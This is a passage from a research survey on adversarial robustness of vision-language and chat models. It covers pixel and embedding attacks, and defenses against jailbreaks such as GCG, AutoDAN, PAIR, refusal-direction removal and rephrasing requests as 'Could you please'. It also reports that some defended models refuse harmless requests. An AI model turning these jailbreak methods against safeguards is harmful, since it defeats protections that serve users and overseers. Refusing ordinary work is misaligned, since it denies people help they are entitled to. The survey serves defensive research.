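Choi and colleagues support the word "robust" in their title with three kinds of visualization. The first plots the loss around the trained weights and shows Aether's model in a flatter basin. The second shows attention maps for images with 20 times the usual noise, where only Aether's maps come to resemble those of the clean image. The third reconstructs images from the model's late layers under 50 times the usual noise. All the noise is random, and Choi and colleagues did not test perturbations optimized by an attacker, which can make a model fail even when they are much smaller than the random noise it withstands.

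### Noise in the finetuning of chat models

Aether's designers cite random noise in language models as one inspiration, and the best-known example is NEFTune. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, finetuned language models on examples of instructions and good responses, and added noise to the word embeddings at each step. For a text of $L$ word pieces with embeddings of $d$ numbers, the noise is

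$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\;U(-1,1)$$

They borrowed this scaling from FreeLB, whose random starting perturbation has the same form, and left out the gradient steps. The noise has a length of about $0.58\,\alpha$, which is 2.9 at $\alpha=5$, the smallest value in one set of their experiments. That is 25 times the length of FreeLB's random start at a radius of 0.2, though the embeddings of different models aren't on the same scale.

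On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-2-7B won 29.79% of the comparisons after finetuning on the Alpaca dataset without noise and 64.69% after finetuning with it. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The noise also made answers longer, and human and machine judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the gain.

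"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" gives clearer evidence of regularization than the VILLA experiments do. Models trained with NEFTune had much higher loss on the training data than models trained without it, and slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. Both losses were computed without noise, so noise during evaluation can't explain the difference. NEFTune's answers to training prompts also copied the reference answers less closely. These results don't measure robustness to attacks. The paper also warns that using the method on LLaMA-2-Chat, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests, may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output.

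In models that also accept images, the evidence for plain noise is weaker. *UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of random and worst-case noise. Su and colleagues finetuned Janus-Pro-7B, which both answers questions about images and generates images, for 16,000 steps with a perturbation limit of 0.02. On VQA, ordinary finetuning scored 79.5, higher than finetuning with either adversarial perturbations of the image embeddings (78.9) or random noise on them (78.5). Limiting how far the adversarial perturbations could turn an embedding raised the score to 79.6, just above ordinary finetuning, and also replaying the hardest examples raised it to 80.2.

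Su and colleagues' own method scores higher. It decodes each perturbed embedding into an image and feeds the image back into the model. Decoding alone raised the score to 81.5, and filtering the images for agreement with the text and replaying hard ones raised it to 83.4. Su and colleagues explain that perturbed embeddings often correspond to no realistic image, so training on them teaches the model little about images. The embedding versions are baselines in a paper that promotes the alternative, and each has only one score, so the 0.4-point difference is weak evidence. The larger gap between embeddings and decoded images is harder to dismiss. The paper also reports a 6.2-point gain on AdVQA as evidence of "adversarial robustness", but AdVQA consists of hard questions, not attacks on the model.

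Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, combined masking with random noise, whereas MANGO combined it with adversarial noise. While finetuning the multimodal chat models LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, they mixed Gaussian noise into about 10% of the image embeddings that enter the language model and replaced another 2% with a mask vector. Extra loss terms trained the model to recover the image encoder's clean features from a middle layer of the language model. Scores rose on most of 18 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL's VQA score, for instance, rose from 82.2 to 83.4.

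In Parikh and colleagues' ablation, removing the masking, which covered a small share of the embeddings, lowered scores more than removing the noise did on 11 of the 14 benchmarks. Every version kept the recovery losses, so the study did not test the effect of noise without them.

They also damaged the test images with visual noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, which they call non-adversarial corruptions. With the strongest visual noise, ordinary LLaVA lost 4.5 points on GQA and the model trained with their method lost 3.1. So some of the benefit of training with noise in the embeddings carries over to pixel corruptions that are not chosen to fool the model.

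In *Explore How to Inject Beneficial Noise in MLLMs*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator whose noise lowers the loss, the opposite of MANGO's goal. The generator reads the image and the question, predicts a mean and a variance, and adds noise with those statistics to the image embeddings of a frozen model. It also adds noise at inference. On Qwen2.5-VL, they report higher average accuracy than with finetuning all the weights. Much of that gain may come from the learned mean, which shifts each embedding in a useful direction and works more like a small added layer than like noise.

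## 2021–2023: Attacks on pixels, and what feature perturbations leave out

Su and colleagues objected that perturbed embeddings often correspond to no realistic image. Attackers who edit a picture are limited further, to the feature changes that small pixel changes can produce. VILLA's perturbation ball extends equally far in every direction, so the protection its training gives depends on how well the ball matches those feature changes.

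### A pixel ball becomes an ellipsoid

Let $g$ be the image encoder, as before. For a small pixel change $\delta$, a linear approximation gives

$$g(x+\delta)\approx g(x)+J\delta$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each feature number changes with each pixel value. It stretches some pixel directions more than others. Along certain perpendicular pixel directions, a change of length 1 in the $i$-th direction changes the features by a length $\sigma_i$, and these stretch factors are the singular values of $J$. If the attacker can use any pixel change with an $\ell_2$ length of at most $r$, the reachable feature changes fill an ellipsoid with half-axes of length $r\sigma_i$. Most attacks limit the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead. The allowed pixel changes then form a cube, which $J$ turns into a slanted box, but the same argument applies.

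Suppose, as a constructed example, that there are two feature numbers, the singular values are 10 and 0.1, and the pixel radius is 0.1. The reachable set is then an ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 0.01, so it is a hundred times as long as it is wide. The table compares this ellipse with training balls of three sizes.

| Radius of the training ball | Share of the ball that pixel changes can reach | Share of the reachable set inside the ball |
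|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 61% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% |

A ball of radius 0.5 misses the worst reachable point, which lies at a distance of 1, and almost 98% of the ball's area cannot be reached by any allowed pixel change. A ball large enough to cover the whole ellipse is 99% unreachable. The mismatch grows with the number of dimensions. With five singular values of 10 and five of 0.1, the reachable set would fill one ten-billionth of the ball that covers it.

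These percentages overstate the waste in one respect. PGD follows the gradient instead of sampling the ball evenly, so what matters is how the gradient lies relative to the ellipse. Suppose the loss is linear in the features and its gradient $h$ has length 1. An attacker inside the training ball can raise the loss by 0.5 whichever way $h$ points. An attacker who changes pixels can raise it by

$$r\,\lVert J^\top h\rVert_2$$

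This is 1 when $h$ points along the long axis and 0.01 when it points along the short one. The pixel attack therefore does twice as much damage as the training perturbations along the long axis, but only one-fiftieth as much along the short axis. The two do equal damage when $h$ is about 60 degrees from the long axis.

A training algorithm could search inside the ellipsoid instead of the ball. But it would need $J$, or at least gradients through the encoder, and avoiding those gradients was one practical reason for perturbing features.

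Real encoders do seem to stretch space very unevenly, since enormous pixel changes can leave the features almost unchanged. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until an encoder's features for it resembled those of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise to a person. A question-answering model gave the same answer for both images in 87.1% of cases, excluding questions for which the blank image already produced that answer. Two captioning models repeated their caption for the photograph word for word in 74.0% and 81.0% of cases.

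Images that look much the same can also have very different features. In a second version, they started with an ordinary photograph and imitated the features of other images while keeping the noise low enough that the photograph still looked much the same. They concluded that the encoders are "very chaotic in nature". They limited the noise by running fewer and smaller steps, without a fixed radius, and their encoders described whole images instead of detected boxes, so the experiment gives no half-axes for the detector that UNITER uses. Gan and colleagues don't report VILLA's radius either, so nobody can say how VILLA's ball compares with the features an attacker can reach.

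### The detector can change its boxes

The linear approximation assumes that a small pixel change moves the features a little. With a detector, it can replace them altogether.

Faster R-CNN proposes many overlapping boxes, then uses non-max suppression to keep one for each object. This selection isn't a smooth function, so a gradient can't pass through it, and a small pixel change can alter which boxes remain. In the kitchen photograph, the detector might drop the stove and keep a second box around a cupboard, so one of the 36 vectors would describe a different object at a different place. VILLA's training never includes this case. Geometrically, the reachable set includes separate points far from the ellipsoid, and a ball of any reasonable size would miss them.

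Pixel attacks sharply reduce the accuracy of object detectors. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites earlier work in which an attack cut accuracy on the Pascal VOC 2007 detection benchmark from 70% to 5% for Faster R-CNN and from 68% to 20% for SSD300. These figures measure object detection, not question answering, but a vision-language model would receive the resulting missing or wrong boxes as input.

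### Pixel attacks on models with a frozen detector

Attacks on question-answering models are older than VILLA. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) reports an experiment in which pixel changes made two models give the attacker's chosen answer in 100% of cases. Both models came before the transformers that VILLA trains.

*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test of a transformer with region features. Evtimov and colleagues attacked models that classify memes as hateful or not, which depends on how the picture and the text combine. Three of the models, including VisualBERT, feed region features from a frozen Faster R-CNN and word pieces into one transformer, much as UNITER does. Evtimov and colleagues measured how many correctly classified memes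 each attack caused the models to misclassify.

Their most successful attack on these models uses only the public detector. Many hateful memes in the dataset have a harmless twin with the same text and a different picture. The attacker changes the pixels of the hateful picture until one of the detector's intermediate layers gives nearly the same output as it does for the twin. If $u$ is that layer, $x$ the picture and $x_{\text{twin}}$ the twin's picture, the attack solves

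$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert u(x+\delta)-u(x_{\text{twin}})\rVert_2$$

The detector computes both its boxes and its region features from this layer, so the attack doesn't need a gradient through non-max suppression. It also needs no access to the meme classifier. It flipped the classifier's predictions on 45% of the 483 memes that had a twin, while random noise of the same size flipped between 5% and 8%.

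They also tried an attack with full access to the classifier, in two steps:

1. Hold the text and the region features fixed, add one extra vector to the image sequence, and search for the value of that vector that makes the transformer answer wrongly.
2. Change the pixels until the detector outputs that vector for every box it proposes.

The first step attacks the model in feature space, and the second turns the result into an image. The procedure flipped the classification of only 24% of the memes. One possible reason is that the first step can find a feature vector that no image produces. Another is that the detector's boxes are unstable, since Evtimov and colleagues expected gradient descent through the detector to be unstable. They treat 24% as a lower bound, and the true figure must be higher because an attacker with full access could also run the first attack. Against models that use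 an ordinary image network instead of a detector, an attacker with the same access flipped 98%.

These numbers might look better elsewhere, for two reasons. The models were right on only about 60% of the memes to begin with, so many of their correct answers were probably close calls. The pixel radius was also 0.1, about 25 out of 255 if the color values run from 0 to 1, which is much larger than in most later attacks.

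Evtimov and colleagues note that VILLA perturbs features during training, but that its developers had not "produced images that generate those features". They recommend making the image feature extraction more robust. VILLA leaves the detector frozen, so it could help only by making the transformer tolerate the changed features. The twin attack tries to reproduce the features of an entirely different picture, which is probably a much larger change than VILLA's perturbations.

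No published attack appears to have sent pixel perturbations through the detector to UNITER or VILLA themselves, so there is no direct evidence on whether VILLA resists pixel attacks better than UNITER. The geometry and the meme experiments make a large improvement seem unlikely, though learning to tolerate small feature changes might still help against the weakest attacks.

### Models that take image patches directly

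Vision transformers, which replaced detectors mainly because detectors are slow, narrow the gap between pixel and embedding perturbations in several ways.

The ViT-B/16 encoder, for example, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three color channels, each patch has 768 values, which a linear map turns into an embedding of 768 numbers. The linear approximation is exact at this layer. If the map is invertible, every change to the embedding corresponds to exactly one change to the pixels, although that change may be large or push a color outside its valid range. The ellipsoid depends only on the map, so a developer could compute it once and use it for every patch of every image. There are no boxes that could jump, and the attacker and defender can both compute gradients all the way to the pixels.

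The stretching at this layer also seems milder than in the constructed example. Choi and colleagues' anisotropy of 8.4 for pixel noise is a ratio of variances, so the longest half-axis was about 2.9 times the shortest, compared with 100 times in the example.

This applies only to perturbations of the patch embeddings. Parikh and colleagues, for instance, added their noise after the whole image encoder, so all the encoder's nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the perturbed embeddings. The reachable set may then have a complicated shape again.

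### Co-Attack: changing the picture and the text together

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, attacked three models that do not use object detectors. ALBEF and TCL fuse the outputs of an image encoder and a text encoder in a third network, while CLIP compares the two encoders' outputs directly. The attacker could change each color value by at most 2 out of 255, using ten PGD steps, and replace one word piece of the text. The new word piece came from BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to find replacements.

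Tasks such as finding the right caption for a picture have no fixed set of classes, so the usual attack on the classification loss doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for perturbed inputs that maximize the KL divergence between the embeddings of the perturbed and clean inputs.

Attacking both inputs separately has a drawback. The changed picture moves the embedding one way and the changed word moves it another, and the two shifts can partly cancel. In one example, a changed picture alone turned the model's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but adding a separately chosen word change made the attack fail. Their method, Co-Attack, therefore changes the text first and then fits the picture to it. The text goes first because words are harder to optimize than pixels. Write $m(x,t)$ for the fused embedding of picture $x$ and text $t$, and $t'$ for the changed text. The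 changed picture $x'$ then maximizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(m(x',t'),\,m(x,t')\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(m(x',t'),\,m(x,t)\big)$$

The first term makes the change to the picture add to the effect of the changed word. The second pushes the combined result away from the clean pair, so the two changes work in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, and any value of at least 1 gave similar results. For CLIP, which has no fused embedding, the attack pushes the changed picture's embedding away from those of both the clean picture and the changed text.

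The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for caption retrieval on two datasets of captioned photographs. CLIP here uses the ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Attack | ALBEF, Flickr30k | ALBEF, COCO | CLIP, Flickr30k | CLIP, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 7.70 | 15.00 | 19.60 | 24.92 |
| Image only | 60.00 | 54.30 | 56.20 | 41.34 |
| Both, separately | 65.70 | 60.54 | 64.00 | 46.34 |
| Co-Attack | 70.60 | 58.84 | 73.80 | 50.98 |

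A pixel change too small for most people to notice broke retrieval about half the time. Changing the text as well raised that rate by only 5 to 8 points, and coordinating the two changes, as Co-Attack does, usually raised it further. Zhang and colleagues say that Co-Attack beat every earlier attack, but their table has exceptions, such as ALBEF on COCO, where attacking the image and text separately worked better.

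The cancellation is clear on visual entailment, the task of judging whether a picture supports a sentence. An image-only attack on ALBEF's classification loss succeeded 77.30% of the time, separate attacks on both inputs 70.57%, and Co-Attack 79.27%. Changing the words as well as the picture added only about 2 points, and only when the attacker coordinated the two changes.

VILLA perturbs one modality at a time, a choice that made little difference to clean accuracy. But these results show that an attacker gains from changing both inputs, though the gain is modest compared with what changing the image alone achieves. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any adversarially trained models, so their figures show how vulnerable ordinary models are but don't measure how perturbing embeddings during training would have changed that.

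An attacker who doesn't have the target model can craft inputs on a similar one, but Co-Attack's inputs transfer poorly. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) reports that Co-Attack succeeded 77.16% of the time on ALBEF, where it computed its gradients, and 15.21% on TCL, which has the same architecture. Later, with a pixel radius of 8 out of 255, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) reached 97.26% on TCL with inputs crafted on ALBEF, and close to 100% on every model they attacked directly, in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. The larger radius explains some of the difference, but how much is unknown.

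The five models that *VLATTACK* targeted include ViLT, which feeds image patches straight into one transformer. Later work points to the image encoder as the weak part. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients through the encoder alone and still fools current models. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Jain, Arık and Thakur explain that developers who reuse an encoder pretrained on other data also inherit its weakness to pixel changes, and the misleading features then spread to the rest of the model.

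### Adversarial VQA: people as attackers

VILLA's developers tested it on one benchmark of adversarial questions, *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021). Linjie Li, Zhe Gan and Jingjing Liu, who had also worked on MANGO, built the benchmark with Jie Lei. They showed crowd workers a picture and gave them up to five attempts to write a question that a model would get wrong. For each question, the system picked the model at random from LXMERT and the two sizes of UNITER. Nine other people then answered each question that fooled the model. Li and colleagues collected questions in three rounds and retrained the models on the new questions after each round. The benchmark has 243,000 questions about 37,900 images. It is separate from AdVQA, which Sheng and colleagues released in the same month.

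Retraining on thousands of earlier questions didn't make the models noticeably harder to fool. Workers needed an average of 1.6 attempts per image in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Extra training" means the training data include the questions from Adversarial VQA. The first row is the detector-based model of Anderson and colleagues, which has no large-scale pretraining.

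| Model | VQA | Adversarial VQA | VQA, extra training | Adversarial VQA, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues' model | 67.60 | 19.71 | 67.52 | 22.78 |
| UNITER base | 72.70 | 18.81 | 72.66 | 24.10 |
| VILLA base | 73.37 | 19.68 | 74.28 | 26.08 |
| UNITER large | 73.82 | 20.55 | 74.15 | 24.78 |
| VILLA large | 74.58 | 20.42 | 74.24 | 25.32 |

People score about 78 by the same measure. Without extra training, the base VILLA scored 0.87 points higher than UNITER, and the large one scored 0.13 points lower. The base model's lead may not come from adversarial training, because the workers wrote their questions to fool UNITER and LXMERT, and only the successful questions went into the test set. This puts those two models at a disadvantage. Anderson and colleagues' much weaker model, which no worker tried to fool, scored 19.71, about the same as VILLA.

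With extra training, VILLA's lead grew to 1.98 points for the base model and 0.54 for the large one. The scores for each round in Li and colleagues' supplement show no clear pattern. The base model gained 3.5 points on the first round's questions and 0.9 on the third's, while the large model lost 0.4 on the first and gained 1.1 on the third. Perturbing embeddings may help a model learn from hard questions, but the evidence is weak.

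Li and colleagues suggest that the method helps so little because perturbing the embeddings can hardly change which types of question the training data contain or which objects matter in the pictures. Their workers fooled the models mostly with questions that require counting, reading text or reasoning about relations between objects. About 30% of the questions in a hand-labeled sample involved counting, and small changes to the features of a picture with three birds don't teach a model to count birds. The questions may also be so hard for these models that they barely use the picture. After the same extra training, a UNITER that received no image features scored 22.81 on the third round, and the full model scored 23.27.

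As with AdVQA, no worker wrote a question to fool VILLA. The workers chose their questions freely, so the questions have no perturbation radius. A model could be stable under every small change to pixels and words and still answer most of these questions incorrectly.

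## 2021–2026: Do word-embedding perturbations protect against changed words and prompts?

A pixel change passes through an image encoder, which distorts it, before it reaches the transformer. A changed word gets there more directly, because it only swaps one row of the embedding table for another. If $E(a)$ and $E(b)$ are the two rows, a training ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains the swap only when

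$$\lVert E(b)-E(a)\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

Training with a smaller radius may still make the model less sensitive in the direction of the new word, but the min-max objective then never includes the swap itself.

### How far away is another word?

The usual perturbation radii are small. FreeLB used radii between 0.15 and 0.6 on the GLUE tasks, and each radius limited the perturbation of the whole sentence, not of each word. If an attacker replaces $k$ words and each replacement is a distance $d$ away, the total displacement has length $d\sqrt{k}$. Replacing 13 words therefore takes a radius 3.6 times as large as replacing one.

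Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, limited the size of the perturbation to each token separately. They set the limit as a fraction of the average norm of the model's word embeddings. Their main text gives fractions of 0.05 to 0.1, depending on the model, but their appendix lists 0.3 for two of the models.

These fractions can be roughly compared with the distances between words. Two embeddings of length $R$ are $R\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, where $c$ is their cosine similarity (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). They need a similarity of at least 0.995 to be within $0.1R$ of each other, and at least 0.955 to be within $0.3R$. Different words probably don't have vectors that close together, since the model could then hardly tell them apart. This is only an estimate, because Xhonneux and colleagues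 don't report the distances between words, and nobody else seems to have compared them with training radii.

Enlarging the ball can also bring in words that change the correct label. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbor of "good", so a ball around "good" that reached a few of its synonyms would also have reached "bad".

Appending words to a request or rewriting it changes the sequence's length, so no ball around the original embeddings contains the result. If embedding perturbations protect against such attacks, the protection must come from something other than the ball covering them.

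### FreeLB with a longer reach

The best early evidence on word swaps comes from *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from the one behind MANGO. They finetuned BERT on AGNEWS (news articles sorted by topic, averaging 44 words) and on IMDB movie reviews (averaging 208 words), then ran attacks that replace words with near-synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news article and 10% in a review, with a limited number of model queries. The defenses had no access to the attacker's synonym list.

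The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on 1,000 test texts.

| Training | AGNEWS, clean | AGNEWS, TextFooler | AGNEWS, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Added attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
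| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB as published made the classifiers harder to fool, although its developers had aimed only at better accuracy. On AGNEWS, it protected against TextFooler less well than training on attacked texts did, but on IMDB it protected better. Altinisik and colleagues had found that training on perturbed text gave more robustness than training on perturbed embeddings in sentiment analysis, so which method works better evidently depends on the setup.

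FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, takes many more uphill steps, apparently 30 on AGNEWS and 10 on IMDB, and skips the projection back into the ball. It had the highest accuracy under attack in most comparisons, though ordinary FreeLB did better against BERT-Attack on AGNEWS. Unlike adversarial training on pixels, it didn't reduce clean accuracy. TextFooler still made it misclassify about half of the texts, and an attacker with more queries would probably succeed more often.

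Without the projection, the perturbation is still bounded, because $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ can take it at most $t\alpha$ from zero. The number of steps then limits its size, as the radius did before. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also varied the radius while keeping the projection, apparently on AGNEWS.

| Radius | PGD: clean | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
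|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

A radius of 1 gave exactly the same results as no limit, so no perturbation in this experiment was longer than 1. Up to 1, a larger radius helped a lot against TextFooler but inconsistently against BERT-Attack. FreeLB's clean accuracy was highest at a radius of 0.1 and lowest at 1, although Li and colleagues say that clean accuracy also rises with the radius.

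The difference between regularization and protection is clearest in the number of steps. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods without projection. Accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB++. A team that tunes for clean accuracy, as VILLA's developers did, would therefore use far fewer steps than the best protection requires. Li and colleagues suggest that with too many steps, the perturbed texts stop resembling real ones and training on them becomes harmful.

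DNE and ASCC train inside the region spanned by the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, which fits the possible word swaps better than a ball does. When Li and colleagues gave both methods the attacker's synonym list, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Both still scored below FreeLB++, which uses no synonym list. A better-fitting region helps only if the defender guesses the attacker's vocabulary, which training inside a ball doesn't require.

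### Continuous adversarial training of chat models

Someone attacking a chat model usually wants a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. R2D2, a 2024 method, was the earliest successful adversarial training against such jailbreaks. It trained a model on attacks made of real tokens, using an attack called GCG. GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps them for others that make a harmful reply more likely. This takes thousands of model evaluations per training example.

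Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with gradient steps on the embeddings and called the method CAT. For a harmful request $x$, let $y$ be a refusal and $\hat y$ a harmful reply. The search looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i}\;\log f_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

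VILLA's search raises the loss on the right answer, whatever the model predicts instead. For a chat model, that might only turn a refusal into nonsense, which does no harm. Aiming at a specific harmful reply makes the search resemble a real jailbreak more closely. CAT then minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[\log f_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

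The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The last term trains on ordinary conversations $(x',y')$ to keep the model useful. A model can lower the second term indefinitely by pushing the harmful reply's probability toward zero, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that models that did this stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore cut off each of the first two terms once it reaches a set value.

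Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with its own original version $\theta_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, meaning that the ratio of the refusal's likelihood to the harmful reply's should be $e^2\approx7.4$ times what it was in the original model without any attack. The squared loss also penalizes overshooting, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

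R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to update one attack, while CAT and CAPO need 20 to compute one. Xhonneux and colleagues counted about 166 million passes over the whole training for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, so R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as CAPO and about 700 times as much as CAT.

The test used 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points in the table. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, while PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on the target model's replies. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

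| Model and training | GCG success (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | PAIR success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 6.74 |
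| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.51 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5.74 |

Training on embedding perturbations clearly made attacks that use real text less successful, including attacks that append strings, which fall outside any perturbation ball around the original request. PAIR's rewritten requests remained a problem for two of the four CAT models. The figure for R2D2 under PAIR is uncertain because the main text gives 40% and the appendix gives 60%.

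The protection depends on the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same kind of finetuning without them, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, down for Gemma and up for Phi-3. Computing the perturbations with one gradient step instead of ten lowered the success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, at least as much as ten steps did, but reduced usefulness slightly more. They didn't try random noise of the same length, so it is unclear how much the direction of the perturbation matters.

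They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and concluded that the first can stand in for the second. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation that high from only four data points, all of them versions of Gemma. The correlation also covers only GCG, and the PAIR results show that other attacks can behave differently.

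CAT doesn't protect a model whose weights are public against someone who can feed it arbitrary vectors. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the embedding perturbation, their attack broke every model they tested.

Some of the models' apparent safety was a reaction to how requests were phrased. Most training requests were commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and R2D2's refused some commands but answered the same requests when they began with "Could you please". R2D2's model answered 42.5% of 40 harmless commands such as "Tell me a story". Phi-3-mini with CAT answered 65%, and the other models with CAT or CAPO answered at least 90%. On 5,700 exam questions in chat format, however, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, not far below R2D2's 308, while the original Zephyr refused none.

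The effect of the radius is unclear because the main text and appendix contradict each other. The main text describes the expected tradeoff, in which a larger radius makes models more robust but less useful, with some models so robust that they were useless. The appendix describes the opposite effect for the same experiment.

### Perturbing hidden layers

CAT perturbs the first thing the model computes from a word. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a later layer. If $f_1$ is the part of the network before that layer and $f_2$ the part after it, the basic version solves

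$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}L\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed latent adversarial training for failures that the developer can't anticipate. They note that ordinary adversarial training often fails against attacks unlike those used in training. Many different inputs might lead to the same harmful internal state, so training against that state wouldn't require finding the inputs. They used the method to remove trojans (behaviors that a hidden trigger in the input switches on) and to defend against kinds of attack that they had left out of training.

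Their version doesn't target a particular harmful reply. Later in 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues introduced one whose perturbations target a specific harmful behavior, much as CAT's do.

It isn't clear from the coverage argument whether the deeper perturbation protects better. After several layers of attention, one changed word can alter the activations at many positions, and a ball of a given radius doesn't correspond to any simple set of texts. Finding out requires attacking the models.

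### What other groups found

All of these chat-model results come from now-outdated models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Later tests by other groups are more useful for judging the methods than for judging any particular model.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: one with only its original safety training, one with adversarial training on the embeddings, and one with latent adversarial training at the fourth layer. They attacked each version by removing from its activations the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

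Under this attack, the embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of requests, the original 20.4% and the latent-trained one 16.9%. Embedding training helped somewhat, but latent training probably made little difference, since the intervals for the latent-trained and original models overlap. Latent training concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions, and two of them explained about 74% of the variance, compared with about 54% in the original. Abbas and colleagues think this made the attack more effective. The attack requires full access to the model, so the result doesn't show how the three versions handle ordinary jailbreak prompts.

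In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) tested Sheshadri and colleagues' latent training against twelve kinds of jailbreak prompt on four newer models. On three of them, it achieved higher peak safety than their own defense, which edits activations while the model runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent training reduced the model's usefulness much more. The safety advantage they found for latent training is credible because they were promoting a competing method. However, latent training had about twice as much training data.

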